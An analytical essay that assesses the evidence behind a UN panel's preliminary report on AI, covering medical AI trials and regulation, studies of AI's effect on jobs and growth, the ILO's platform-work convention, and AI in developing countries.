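The evidence is weak by GRADE standards for the United Nations preliminary report's claim that a Russian health assistant was 93% accurate, against 85% for a foreign rival. The panel relied on a trade magazine article, Scientific Computing World's *SberHealth's GigaChat-powered AI health assistant displays high diagnostic accuracy in tests*. The magazine was more careful than the panel, beginning its summary line with "SBER claims".

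Salmon (2025) reports in *GigaChat AI assistant achieves 93% accuracy in medical diagnoses* that a Russian research institute tested the assistant, which it had helped develop, on 30 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. No real patients took part. The assistant received the age, sex and symptoms described in each case, then asked for more information in a simulated conversation. It got 28 diagnoses right. The institute called the experiment exploratory and suggested adding more cases.

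The 85% figure probably comes from Microsoft, whose method the institute had followed. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes Microsoft's test, which used 304 cases from the same journal. If the figure comes from that test, the two systems faced different cases, and the difference in their scores could be due entirely to one set being easier.

Thirty cases is also a very small sample. A 95% confidence interval for 28 correct out of 30 runs from about 79% to 98%, which includes the rival's 85%. Three more mistakes would have lowered the assistant's score to 83%, below the rival's.

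The table applies GRADE to this claim and to MASAI's finding on cancer detection:

| | MASAI | Health assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | AI-supported reading detects more cancers | The assistant assesses patients more accurately than a rival |
| Starting level | High, as a randomised trial | Low, as a comparison without random assignment |
| Risk of bias | No serious concern | Lower: a co-developer ran the test, and the rival probably had different cases |
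| Indirectness | No serious concern for Sweden | Lower by two levels: published cases and simulated conversations, and diagnosis instead of triage |
| Imprecision | No serious concern: 29% more cancers, with an interval from 9% to 51% | Lower: 30 cases |
| Publication bias | Little reason for suspicion | Suspected: one small test of a company's product |
| Certainty | High | Very low |

Neither claim is rated down for inconsistency, because each comes from a single study. GRADE has separate rules for studies of diagnostic accuracy, which can start at high certainty, but the assistant's claim would still end at very low.

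Not every claim based on MASAI deserves a high rating. The finding that AI-supported reading is not much worse on interval cancers might get moderate certainty, because the result came so close to the limit. A claim that it reduces interval cancers would get low or moderate, and a claim that it saves lives would get low at best, because nobody measured deaths. Reviewers could disagree with any of these ratings by a level, but it is hard to see how they could give the two claims in the table the same rating, as the panel's wording does.

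The Russian test is some evidence of ability, since solving 28 difficult published cases is impressive if the model had not seen them in training. But these were cases such as Whipple disease, a rare infection that most doctors never see, while triage mostly means picking out the few urgent cases from many ordinary complaints.

### Where general-purpose AI breaks the chain

The usual steps assume that the product a regulator approves is the one researchers tested. The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of its software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, against 87.1% for the older one. The two versions performed almost identically on interval cancers. The update looks like an improvement, but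 under MASAI's method the score decides which women's mammograms a second radiologist reads, so a hospital that installs the update is using a slightly different system from the one in the trial.

An AI model needs monitoring even if the model itself doesn't change. When researchers installed Google's mammography system at 12 British sites without letting it affect care, they had to reset its threshold for flagging cancer because the data differed from what they had used before. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* therefore recommends continuous monitoring.

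General-purpose models change faster, and often without the hospital's involvement. The Kenyan trial used a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, which was more than a year old when the journal accepted the results. Agweyu and colleagues call their findings "a temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability". A newer model might well do better, but it might make no difference if the main obstacle is that clinicians ignore good advice.

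American regulators have a partial solution for products that change. Under guidance that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) completed in December 2024, a manufacturer can describe planned updates and how it will test them, then make those updates without a new application. This suits a company that controls its own mammography software, but it is harder for a company like Penda, which builds on a model that another company trains and replaces.

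The largest gap comes from how regulators define a medical device. In both the European Union and the United States, the definition depends mainly on the manufacturer's intended purpose, as shown by labels, instructions and advertising. Software sold to detect breast cancer is a device, while a chatbot sold as a general assistant usually is not, even if it answers the same question. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it invited people to connect their medical records but stated that the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

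The UN Panel reports that one in four chatbot conversations relates to health or wellness, and calls for guardrails against "inadvertent clinical use". But most of this use is deliberate: someone who types in her symptoms wants a diagnosis, and a disclaimer will not change that. The chatbot does not have to go through any of the steps from trial to monitoring before it answers her.

The panel distinguishes AI built for one task from general-purpose AI. It says that task-specific systems are easier to govern and that diagnostic AI fits existing regulation. Both points are probably right, but the sources are odd. For the first, the panel cites a review of the politics of digital farming. For the second, it cites a trial of AI note-taking and doctors' well-being, and a comparison of language models with health professionals. Judging by their titles, none is about medical regulation. A WHO official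 or a device regulator helping with the draft would probably have suggested better sources.

### What the WHO and regulators have done

The WHO has used the full method for digital tools before. In its 2019 guideline on digital health, it rated the evidence with GRADE and recommended decision support on mobile devices for health workers, provided the tasks were already part of their job. The guideline predates large language models.

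The WHO's guidance on AI explains how to govern medical AI in general. In 2021 a WHO expert group set out six ethical principles, including protecting people's autonomy, keeping someone accountable and making systems transparent. In October 2023 the WHO published advice for regulators on subjects such as documenting how a system was developed, testing it for its intended use and checking the quality of the data. Neither document assesses whether a given tool helps patients, so a health minister still has to look elsewhere for that.

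The WHO turned to general-purpose models in January 2024, issuing more than 40 recommendations on large multimodal models, which can take in text, images and other data. It lists patients looking up their own symptoms as one of the main uses. It recommends that governments assign an agency to assess and approve models intended for health care. It also recommends independent audits after release for models used on a large scale.

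Few governments have the rules this would require. In November 2025 the WHO's European office published a survey of 50 countries in which only four had a national strategy for AI in health, and fewer than one in ten had liability standards for it.

The FDA has moved towards lighter regulation of some AI. In January 2026 it revised its guidance on decision support, widening the range of software it does not intend to regulate as a device. The exemption covers tools that advise a health professional who can check the reasons for the advice. A tool like AI Consult might qualify, and clinics could then use it without a regulator having to review it first. Software that gives patients a diagnosis does not qualify, but the FDA still has to show that the manufacturer intended it to diagnose.

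The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices. These requirements also depend on a system's intended purpose, so a general chatbot can fall outside the medical rules but still be subject to the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models.

Independent audits after release are the WHO proposal that best fits chatbots, because auditors can examine how people use the product, whatever the company says it is for. They could check a sample of health conversations for dangerous advice, repeat the check after each major update, and follow some users to find out whether they sought care in time. The choice of which authority should order these audits is political, but any auditor would need conversation records that only the companies hold.

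## Labour: from exposure scores and payroll data to labour standards

Labour economists can rarely run the randomised trials that health researchers rely on, because nobody can give AI to a random half of a country's employers and keep it from the rest. Instead, they estimate which jobs AI could affect, then check whether people in those jobs do worse than others. Governments, employers and unions negotiate most of the rules about work, and do so at the global level in the International Labour Organization (ILO).

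### How an exposure index works

Occupational exposure is an estimate of how much of a job's work AI could do or assist. The ILO's current index comes from *Generative AI and jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025). It draws on nearly 30,000 work tasks and more than 50,000 human assessments, according to Harrington in *What ILO's Global Index tells us about GenAI and jobs*. Much of this material came from Poland. International experts then discussed the ratings over several rounds, and the researchers used the results to build an AI assistant that predicts a score for each task in the international classification of occupations. They then sorted the exposed occupations into four categories, from low to high exposure.

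*Generative AI and Jobs* (Párraga Pérez, 2025) reports that about 25% of the world's workers are in occupations with some exposure to generative AI, and 3.3% are in the highest exposure category. Clerical jobs are among the most exposed.

A made-up example of a payroll clerk shows how such a score works:

| Task | Exposure (0 to 1) | Share of working time |
|---|---|---|
| Entering hours from timesheets | 0.9 | 10% |
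| Calculating pay and deductions | 0.8 | 15% |
| Writing standard letters | 0.7 | 5% |
| Answering colleagues' questions about pay | 0.4 | 40% |
| Settling disputes over pay | 0.2 | 30% |

The average of the five scores is 0.60. But the clerk spends 70% of her week on the two tasks that AI does worst, so weighting each task by the time she spends on it lowers her score to 0.47.

An average also hides how exposure varies between tasks. A job with five tasks that each score 0.6 would have the same average as the clerk's. But AI might take over the clerk's timesheets completely and only help a little with each task in the other job. The ILO's categories partly account for this because they reflect the spread of an occupation's scores as well as the average.

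Exposure scores don't show whether AI would be cheaper than a clerk, whether her employer's records are organised well enough for AI to use, or what she would do with the time she saved. They also go out of date as models improve.

Other indices measure different things. A widely used American index gives a task full weight if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and half weight if the model would need extra software to do so. Anthropic publishes an index of what people use its model Claude for. An occupation can rank high on one of these indices and low on the other without either being wrong.

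### From exposure to jobs

Suppose AI cuts the labour needed for each unit of output by 30%. A firm that spent 100 hours writing 100 reports now needs 70 hours. To keep all 100 hours of work, it has to sell 100 ÷ 0.7, or about 143 reports, which is 43% more. If sales rise by only 20%, the firm needs 84 hours, so employment falls by 16%.

How much more the firm sells depends partly on the price. If labour is its only cost and it passes on the whole saving, a report becomes 30% cheaper. Customers who spend the same amount then buy 43% more reports, and employment stays level. If labour is only half the cost, the price falls by 15%. Customers who spend the same amount then buy about 18% more reports, and the firm needs 18% fewer hours of work.

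People who lose work in one occupation may also find it in a newly created one. The UN Panel's preliminary report notes that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. Its executive summary gives the starting year as 1945 and omits that the figure is American. Either way, the change took more than 70 years, so it is little help to someone looking for a first job now.

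### Young workers in the United States

The best-known evidence that people may already be losing jobs to AI comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses records from ADP, which runs the payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. The sample covers firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which together have between 3.5 and 5 million employees.

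The researchers divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as much as in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

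The gap was 15% in data up to July 2025. News stories at the time reported 13%, which came from a different calculation that adjusted for shocks to individual firms. Comparing the old 13% with the new 19% overstates how fast the gap has grown.

Older workers show no comparable gap, and the study found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% overall. Both figures may be a little high, because the sample includes only firms that survived the whole period, which grew faster than the national average. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than pushing more of them out, and base pay changed little. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to do a task for them, while employment was flat or rising where they use it more as an assistant.

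Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Employment in more and less exposed occupations had diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they control for the education that occupations require, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. But the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which makes high rates a less convincing explanation.

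A check against public data in November 2026 gave more reason for caution. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) compared young workers in exposed jobs with young workers in other jobs, then subtracted the same difference for older workers. On this measure, young workers' employment fell by about 16% in government data on industries and about 12% in the national household survey. Another way of combining the same survey data gave a fall of only about 2%, which could be chance.

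They then applied the method to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and their aftermaths, and found relative falls of about 15% and 18%, which generative AI could not have caused. But older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in those recessions, whereas this time their employment held up. That difference fits the idea that AI replaces beginners more easily than experienced staff, although the estimate for older workers is imprecise.

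### The Danish results

Denmark's official records allow researchers to follow each worker and employer over time. The first version of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, by Humlum and Vestergaard, linked these records to two surveys from late 2023 and 2024, covering 25,000 workers and 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations. The researchers could therefore compare workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with those that had not, instead of relying on an exposure score.

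Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's launch, with estimates precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2%. This also held for early-career jobs and for people who used chatbots intensively. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), the revised version of the paper, keeps that result but adds that work had changed a good deal in other ways. Employers had reorganised tasks and created new ones, such as checking what AI produces. Workers who adopted chatbots were moving into better-paid occupations, but too few had done so to affect average earnings.

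The UN Panel cites the American and Danish studies together and calls the evidence on productivity "mixed and institution-dependent". Neither finding it quotes is about productivity, and the studies differ in too many ways to show that institutions explain their different results.

The studies also conflict less than the panel's sentence suggests. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that Humlum and Vestergaard looked for the American pattern in Denmark and found a similar decline among early-career workers, but that the decline was not strongly linked to whether employers had adopted AI. The studies therefore disagree mainly about the cause.

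### What would settle the question

Something other than AI may have hurt young people in these occupations in both countries. That would explain why Danish employers with and without AI show the same decline.

Another possibility is that AI also reduces hiring at firms that have not adopted it. A firm might stop recruiting juniors because it expects to need fewer of them in two years, or it might lose customers to a competitor that uses AI. Comparing adopters with other firms would miss both effects. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise this problem and add that researchers often measure adoption poorly.

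Timing may matter too. The Danish results stop at the end of 2024, about two years after ChatGPT's launch. Chatbots then could draft an email or a piece of code, but were much worse than current AI agents at completing a long task alone.

Meng and Chen conclude that researchers need employers' records of whom they recruited, which leavers they replaced and whose contracts they ended, linked to data on how those employers used AI beforehand. If AI is the reason firms cut back on juniors, heavy early users should have done so sooner than similar firms. The few studies of this kind have conflicting results. One found that American firms that adopted AI slowed their junior hiring, while another found that firms using the coding assistant Copilot hired more entry-level software engineers. Repeating the Danish study with data from 2025 and 2026 would be a good start, since the surveys and the links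 to official records already exist.

The UN Panel wants countries to update their statistics and AI developers to share more data. Developers can show what people use a chatbot for, but they usually cannot see whether a customer hires a replacement when a trainee leaves.

For now, a panel using the IPCC's scale could have high confidence that employment of young Americans in exposed occupations has fallen behind, but low confidence that AI is the main reason. A government may want to act on the first finding before anyone has settled the second. Help for young people who cannot find a first job is useful whatever the cause, although a tax on AI would make sense only if AI were the cause.

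### Why the forecasts are so far apart

Estimates of AI's future effect on the economy differ far more than these studies do. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects AI to raise total factor productivity in the United States by no more than 0.71% over ten years. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. His calculation multiplies the share of work that AI will take on by the saving on that work:

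1. AI could affect about 20% of tasks.
2. Within ten years, using it will be profitable for about 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. OODA Loop's *A new look at the economics of AI* rounds this to 5%.
3. In early experiments, AI reduced labour costs by about 27% on average.
4. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the tasks, so the total saving is about 15.4%.
5. Multiplying 4.6% by 15.4% gives 0.71%, or about 0.07% a year.

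The arithmetic is sound for small changes, but the answer depends heavily on steps 2 and 3. If AI could profitably do 40% of tasks and save 30% of their cost, the same multiplication would give 12%, about 17 times as much. The input for step 3 looks especially dated because it comes from experiments on early chatbots.

Acemoglu also leaves out most of what AI might add beyond doing existing work more cheaply. Goldman Sachs, which has forecast a 7% rise in global output over ten years, agreed with him in 2024 that automating many exposed tasks was not yet cost-effective. But according to *Goldman sees significant economic upside from AI adoption*, the bank's economists objected that he had ignored new tasks and the movement of workers into other jobs, which they consider main sources of growth.

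Much higher forecasts assume that AI will do nearly all work, including research. Better AI would then produce new ideas, which would produce still better AI, and a shortage of skilled people would no longer slow the process. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* reports scenarios by Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia in which the economy grows by 18% a year. The article traces the disagreement to assumptions about which work AI can automate, how much institutions slow its adoption and whether it can automate innovation.

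| Forecast | What it measures | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Total factor productivity, United States | 0.07 points a year |
| OECD | Labour productivity, highly exposed countries | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year |
| Goldman Sachs | Global output | 7% over ten years |
| Korinek's fastest scenarios | Total growth in output | 18% a year |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because productivity is not the same as output and the last row includes growth that would have happened without AI. But no adjustment of units would bring Acemoglu's and Korinek's figures close together.

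The UN Panel relies on a survey to show where expert opinion lies within this range. Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, people working on AI, forecasters with a strong record and members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median economist expected total factor productivity to grow by 1.2% a year up to 2030.

The panel's main text attributes that 1.2% a year to AI alone. But the survey asked about total growth, which was already about 1% a year, as the panel's footnote implies. AI might therefore explain 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year, depending on the baseline. The panel also gives the 1.2% a few lines after Acemoglu's figure of under 1%, which covers ten years. A reader who misses the difference in time span will think the two roughly agree, but 1.2% a year compounds to almost 13% over a decade.

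The survey is more informative about why experts disagree. Karger and colleagues cite Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), which collected many of the published forecasts, for the view that people differ mainly over how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by asking all respondents to forecast the economy under the same three scenarios. In the fastest scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030.

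Having everyone assume the same scenario did not remove most of the disagreement, as it would have if Cunningham were right. In the fastest scenario, the median economist forecast growth of 3.5% a year by 2050 and the median AI expert 5.3%, and forecasts varied even more within each group. The economists who expected modest growth mostly argued that new technologies take decades to spread, as electricity did. The scenarios are broad, which weakens the test, because two people who both assume rapid progress may still imagine quite different AI systems.

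Job losses in the fastest scenario look serious, but most adults would still be in the labour force. Economists expected the share of American adults working or looking for work to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, and attributed roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. They gave the scenario a 14% chance, but they answered before most of the progress of 2026, and some would probably give a higher number now.

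Current productivity figures cannot settle the argument. Firms often have to retrain staff and reorganise before they benefit from a new technology, so output can stay flat for years and then rise, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Weak results today are consistent with both Acemoglu's forecast and the early part of a J-curve. A panel could state which results would count against each forecast, for example how many tasks firms find it profitable to hand over to AI by 2028.

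### Rules by negotiation

The ILO makes decisions without waiting for economists to agree. Under its principle of tripartism, governments, employers and workers all take part in those decisions. Each member state sends four delegates to the annual conference: two from the government, one from employers and one from workers. Each delegate can vote independently.

A new labour standard normally takes several years. ILO staff first write a report on law and practice around the world and send governments a questionnaire about what the standard should contain. Governments consult employers' and workers' organisations before they reply. A committee of all three groups discusses a proposed text at one conference, the staff circulate a revised draft, and the committee discusses that draft a year later. The text then needs two-thirds of the conference's votes to pass. It can be a convention, which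 binds the countries that ratify it, or a recommendation, which is only guidance.

Employers and workers together hold half the votes, so a text that both oppose cannot pass. If only one group opposes a text, it needs enough support from governments to block it. This gives people outside government much more power over the wording than they have in the IPCC, where only governments approve the summary.

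### The platform-work convention

The ILO's newest convention covers work that people get through apps and websites, such as driving, delivery and online data work. The ILO published its first paper on the subject, by the labour lawyer Valerio De Stefano, in 2016. In 2025 its conference held the first discussion and decided to develop a convention and a recommendation, according to Co-op News' *International Labour Conference adopts first convention on decent work*. The conference adopted Convention No. 193 on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions.

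Three articles of the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) deal with automated management. Under Article 13, countries must require platforms to tell workers, before they start, if automated systems monitor them or make decisions about their work. Platforms must also tell workers' representatives. Under Article 14, countries are to ensure "responsible use" of these systems, consistent with fundamental rights at work.

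Under Article 15, a worker can ask for a written explanation of a significant decision that harms her working arrangements or her access to work. If the system withholds her pay, suspends her account or dismisses her, she can also ask for a review. Countries must ensure that platforms have "appropriate human involvement" in this process.

A delivery rider who finds her account blocked could therefore ask why, learn that the system had flagged her for fraud, and explain that her phone had lost its signal. It is less clear who would have to consider her explanation. De Stefano, in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, argues that a human reviewer must be able to examine the facts and reverse the decision. That reading is sensible, but the convention provides for a review only "as appropriate", and a platform could argue that a quick look by a clerk is enough.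 De Stefano discloses that he assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, so employers may well read the provision differently.

He also explains why the wording is hard to interpret. The employers' and workers' spokespersons negotiated Articles 14 and 15 behind closed doors, with the committee's chair present. Governments had fewer opportunities to put their views on record, so a judge will find little evidence of what "appropriate" was meant to mean.

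The convention will enter into force 12 months after two countries have ratified it, so it could not bind anyone before June 2027. It will bind only the countries that ratify it, and they may exclude limited categories of platforms or workers after consulting both sides. They must also protect platforms' commercially sensitive information, and platforms will probably cite this protection when workers ask how an algorithm sets their pay.

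### What each approach misses

The negotiators only needed to agree that software was already managing people, which unions and platforms both knew from experience, and that those people should be able to challenge it. They did not need an estimate of how many jobs AI will destroy.

The UN Panel published its preliminary report 19 days after the vote. The section on the economy covers forecasts, market concentration and, in general terms, job quality, but it does not discuss software that assigns shifts, sets pay or blocks workers' accounts. The panel has no member with a background in labour relations, and a trade unionist would probably have raised the subject.

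Employers could have helped the panel too. Meng and Chen cannot tell from public data whether firms froze hiring or stopped replacing people who left. A personnel manager knows which her firm did. She may also have reasons to mislead, and the panel warns that companies exaggerate their use of AI, including when they explain layoffs. Her account would not be enough on its own, but researchers could use it to decide which records to ask for.

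Negotiation also has drawbacks. Nobody at the ILO had to rate the evidence for each article, and the text partly reflects what each side could get in the negotiations. The International Trade Union Confederation had asked De Stefano for a draft convention to support its case. His draft set out procedures for assessing the impact of automated systems and bargaining over them. Article 14 mentions neither, although he argues that countries should read it as promoting such bargaining.

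The convention also covers only platforms, so a warehouse worker or bank clerk whose employer uses the same kind of software gets no rights from it. Ten years passed between the ILO's first paper and the vote, which is a long time for rules about automated systems. However, the right to an explanation should stay useful longer than a rule about a particular technology.

It would be a mistake to seat unions and employers on the UN Panel as negotiators. They can reasonably compromise on a minimum wage, but not on whether the employment gap is 19% or zero. They could suggest questions and comment on drafts while the experts kept control of the findings. The resolution seems to allow this, since it provides for outside consultation. The ILO could then use the findings in its own negotiations. Gmyrek and colleagues intend their exposure index as a basis for such talks between employers and workers.

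But such talks could overlook the people who appear to be losing most. If the American payroll data are a guide, these have so far been mainly young people whom firms did not hire. They have no delegate of their own in Geneva, where unions mainly represent workers who have jobs and employers' organisations represent firms.

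## Development: from local results to findings for the whole world

The best studies of AI and jobs use American payrolls and Danish official records, but most of the world's workers live in poorer countries. Whether a result found in one place holds in another is a question of external validity. People working to reduce poverty and improve health, schooling and farming in poorer countries face this question constantly, because donors and governments keep taking development programmes that worked in one country to others.

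### One test in two places

Suppose a test detects 90% of the people who have a disease and correctly clears 90% of those who do not. A hospital clinic gives it to 1,000 patients, 20% of whom have the disease, and a village screening programme gives it to 1,000 people, 2% of whom have it.

| | Clinic | Village |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correct positive results | 180 | 18 |
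| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Share of positive results that are right | 69% | 16% |

The test is equally accurate in both places, but a positive result in the village is usually wrong. If health workers there refer everyone who tests positive, 116 people travel to hospital and 98 of them are healthy. In a district with one specialist, those 98 take appointments that sick people need, and many lose a day's pay.

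This is the simplest case, because only the share of sick people changes. Usually the accuracy changes too, since the equipment, staff and patients are different.

### Google's eye-disease system

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, but treatment greatly reduces that risk if doctors find the damage in time. Google built an AI system that looks for this damage in photographs of the retina. In a 2019 study of stored photographs from Thailand, it detected about 97% of moderate or worse cases.

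*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), by Beede, Baylor and colleagues, describes what happened when nurses at 11 Thai clinics used the system on patients. Previously, nurses had emailed batches of normal-looking photographs to a specialist and typically waited one to two weeks for an answer. The AI could give a result immediately, but only if it accepted the photograph.

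Google had designed the system to reject poor images. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the pictures, as MIT Technology Review reported in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Clinics told those patients to see a specialist elsewhere on another day. Slow internet connections delayed everyone else. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and staff had screened only 10 in the first two hours.

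The researchers learned this by watching and interviewing nurses. A test on stored photographs could not have revealed it. They changed the procedure as a result. According to *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020), eye specialists began reviewing the rejected images alongside patients' records, which spared some people an unnecessary trip.

The system later detected 91% of sight-threatening cases in Thailand's national screening programme, while retina specialists who read the same patients' images detected 85%, according to *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022). The researchers still warned that any large programme in a poorer country has to take account of local conditions and how clinics work.

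In southern India, the Aravind group of eye hospitals has used Google's system to screen more than 600,000 people. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, compared the system's results with eye doctors' judgements on a random sample of 4,537 photographs from 45 sites. The system detected 97.0% of severe cases and correctly cleared 96.4% of the others. But only 3.7% of the readable photographs showed severe disease, so 50.7% of the positive results for severe disease were right. For a broader category of sight-threatening disease, found in 10.1% of the readable photographs, 67.9% of the positive results were right. If the system were equally accurate in a place where 1% of patients had severe disease, only about 21% of its positive results for severe disease would be right.

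These false alarms did less harm than one might expect from their number, because some of the patients had milder damage that also called for a referral. The system graded four severe cases too low, but those patients still got a referral.

The system could not read 20.9% of the Indian photographs, about the same share as in the Thai clinics, but the staff responded differently. At the Indian sites, they took up to three photographs of each eye and used drops to widen the pupils if all of them failed. Many of these sites also had an eye doctor, either in the building or reviewing cases remotely. At first, patients in Thailand whose photographs were rejected had to go to another clinic.

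The two studies are not perfectly comparable. Beede and colleagues observed how clinics worked, while Brant and colleagues measured accuracy and excluded photographs their graders could not agree on, which were probably the hardest. Google employees took part in both studies.

Results can differ just as much within one country. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* (2022) tested a different product, developed on hospital photographs of patients with widened pupils. Field workers went from house to house in 20 regions of India with a handheld camera and did not use drops to widen pupils. When the system flagged disease that needed a referral, it was right only about 30% of the time. Poor photographs and rarer disease probably each explain part of this. A health ministry would need to know how much each contributes, because a better camera would fix only the photographs.

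### What the UN Panel made of the evidence

In its preliminary report, the UN Panel says that AI screening and an existing care network in India saved "thousands of at-risk patients from preventable blindness", citing the Thai fieldwork and the Indian study. The Thai fieldwork provides no evidence of how many people in India kept their sight. In the Indian study, Brant and colleagues estimate that at least 22,200 people with severe disease have received a referral since 2019, but they did not count how many got treatment or avoided blindness. Eye doctors would have found some of these patients without AI, because they examined everyone at the hospital sites.

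The claim may still be true. Without treatment, half of eyes with the most advanced disease go blind within five years, so thousands of people probably did benefit. The panel could have given the number of referrals and stated that nobody had measured what happened afterwards. Its broader point, that AI has helped where referral and follow-up care were already in place, fits both studies well.

The panel cites a worse source for its claim that pupils have gained from AI tools when teachers were well prepared. The source is a 2017 evaluation of One Laptop per Child, which gave laptops to children in rural Peru. The programme did not involve AI tools of this kind, and the evaluation found no improvement in maths or language scores. Development economists know the study well as a warning against assuming that handing out technology will improve learning, and one of them on the panel would probably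 have caught the error.

The panel is more careful about the economy. It acknowledges that the evidence is biased towards advanced economies, large firms and formal work, and that policy based on it "may not generalize to where two thirds of the world's workers live". A street trader who uses a chatbot to write her advertisements would not appear in payroll studies or most surveys of firms. Even in exposure estimates for Latin America, the exposed jobs are held mainly by educated, formal workers in cities.

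This warning appears twice in the body of the report, but not in the executive summary or the panel's list of subjects it cannot draw confident conclusions about. A minister who reads only the summary will not learn that most of the economic evidence comes from countries unlike hers. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said in the UN press release that the world's uneven capacity to benefit from AI was now "on the record, independently verified". But the panel had reviewed other people's research, and little was available for many countries.

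### Languages

A model that is safe in English can be dangerous in another language. The panel reports that machine translation into or out of Tigrinya, a language spoken by 7 to 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has mistranslated smallpox as syphilis, gonorrhoea as diabetes, and intravenous antibiotics as "intravenous insecticides". The panel concludes that AI systems are not ready for high-stakes use until someone has adapted, constrained and tested them for the language and culture concerned.

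These examples show that machine translation can make dangerous mistakes, but the panel does not report how often it does. A hospital would need to know that before choosing between machine translation and a relative who speaks some English. The error rate could also differ a good deal between translation systems, and the panel does not name the ones that failed.

Safety tests have the same weakness. Models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little machine-readable text, and safeguards designed around misuse in rich countries may miss local crimes. The panel's example is a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language. A developer that tests its model only in English has little idea how the model would respond in such a case.

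More than 7,000 languages are in use. The panel cites an estimate that over 1,000 of them have the data and social foundations for AI but remain poorly served, and recent studies suggest that the gap between these and the dominant languages is not closing. In Rwanda, health workers responded well to a tool that translates into and out of Kinyarwanda, which is encouraging but doesn't show that they treated patients better with it. The Kenyan clinic studies did look at treatment, but the AI support was in English.

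### Warnings of hunger

AI-supported platforms now track food security in more than 90 countries, using data on climate, conflict and the economy. Some aid programmes use forecasts to send families cash when a drought looks likely, before the harvest fails, so that parents do not have to skip meals or sell their animals. The panel cites evidence from 12 countries that this early help can give households more regular and varied meals.

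That is good evidence for early help but weaker evidence for AI, because a family with more money will probably eat better whether a neural network or a rain gauge triggered the payment. To find out what AI adds, researchers would have to test old and new forecasting methods on the same seasons and compare their missed droughts and false alarms. Speed is a more direct benefit. According to the panel, automated monitoring can cut reporting times from weeks or months to hours.

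False alarms matter here for the same reason as in the village screening programme. Severe food crises are rare in most districts, so even an accurate system will often warn of one that never comes. Cash sent to poor families after a false alarm still helps them, but the programme may then have none left when a real crisis comes. The acceptable number of false alarms depends on the size of the aid budget, so a single threshold would suit few countries.

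### What development agencies measure

The panel describes a chain from AI to economic results: the technology exists, people get access to it, organisations adopt it, it spreads, and the economy changes. Tests of a model's abilities cover only the first link. Development agencies are more concerned with the later ones.

The panel reports that UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD), in its 2025 technology report, found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance, and that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. The panel also cites the World Bank's 2025 report on digital progress for the finding that making AI available has produced limited, uneven or harmful results where data, skills and capable institutions are absent. The UN Development Programme also devoted its 2025 Human Development Report to AI.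 Its best-known measure, the Human Development Index, combines life expectancy, schooling and income, so a new AI model raises a country's score only if it improves at least one of these.

A made-up example shows why the later links deserve attention. Of 100 people with severe diabetic eye disease, 60 live near a clinic with a working camera and internet connection. The software detects 97% of them, or about 58. Half of those reach a hospital, so 29 get treatment. Perfect software would raise that to 30. If free transport instead raised the share who reach a hospital from half to three-quarters, about 44 would get treatment.

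An assessment that covers only the software would miss the cheapest improvement. Agency reports also have gaps. National strategies are easy to count but may have changed nothing. The panel similarly criticises measures of AI capacity that are based on investments, training programmes and institutions but often leave out whether people can use what these provide. A ministry also can't learn from a count of strategies whether the next model will be able to read a dark photograph.

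### The agricultural assessment of 2008

Governments have tried to assess a contested technology for poor countries before. In 2002, after the World Bank had discussed genetically modified (GM) crops with companies and campaign groups, the Bank and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization began asking whether the world needed an assessment of agricultural science. More than 800 people took part in consultations, and in 2004 governments agreed to go ahead with the International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD).

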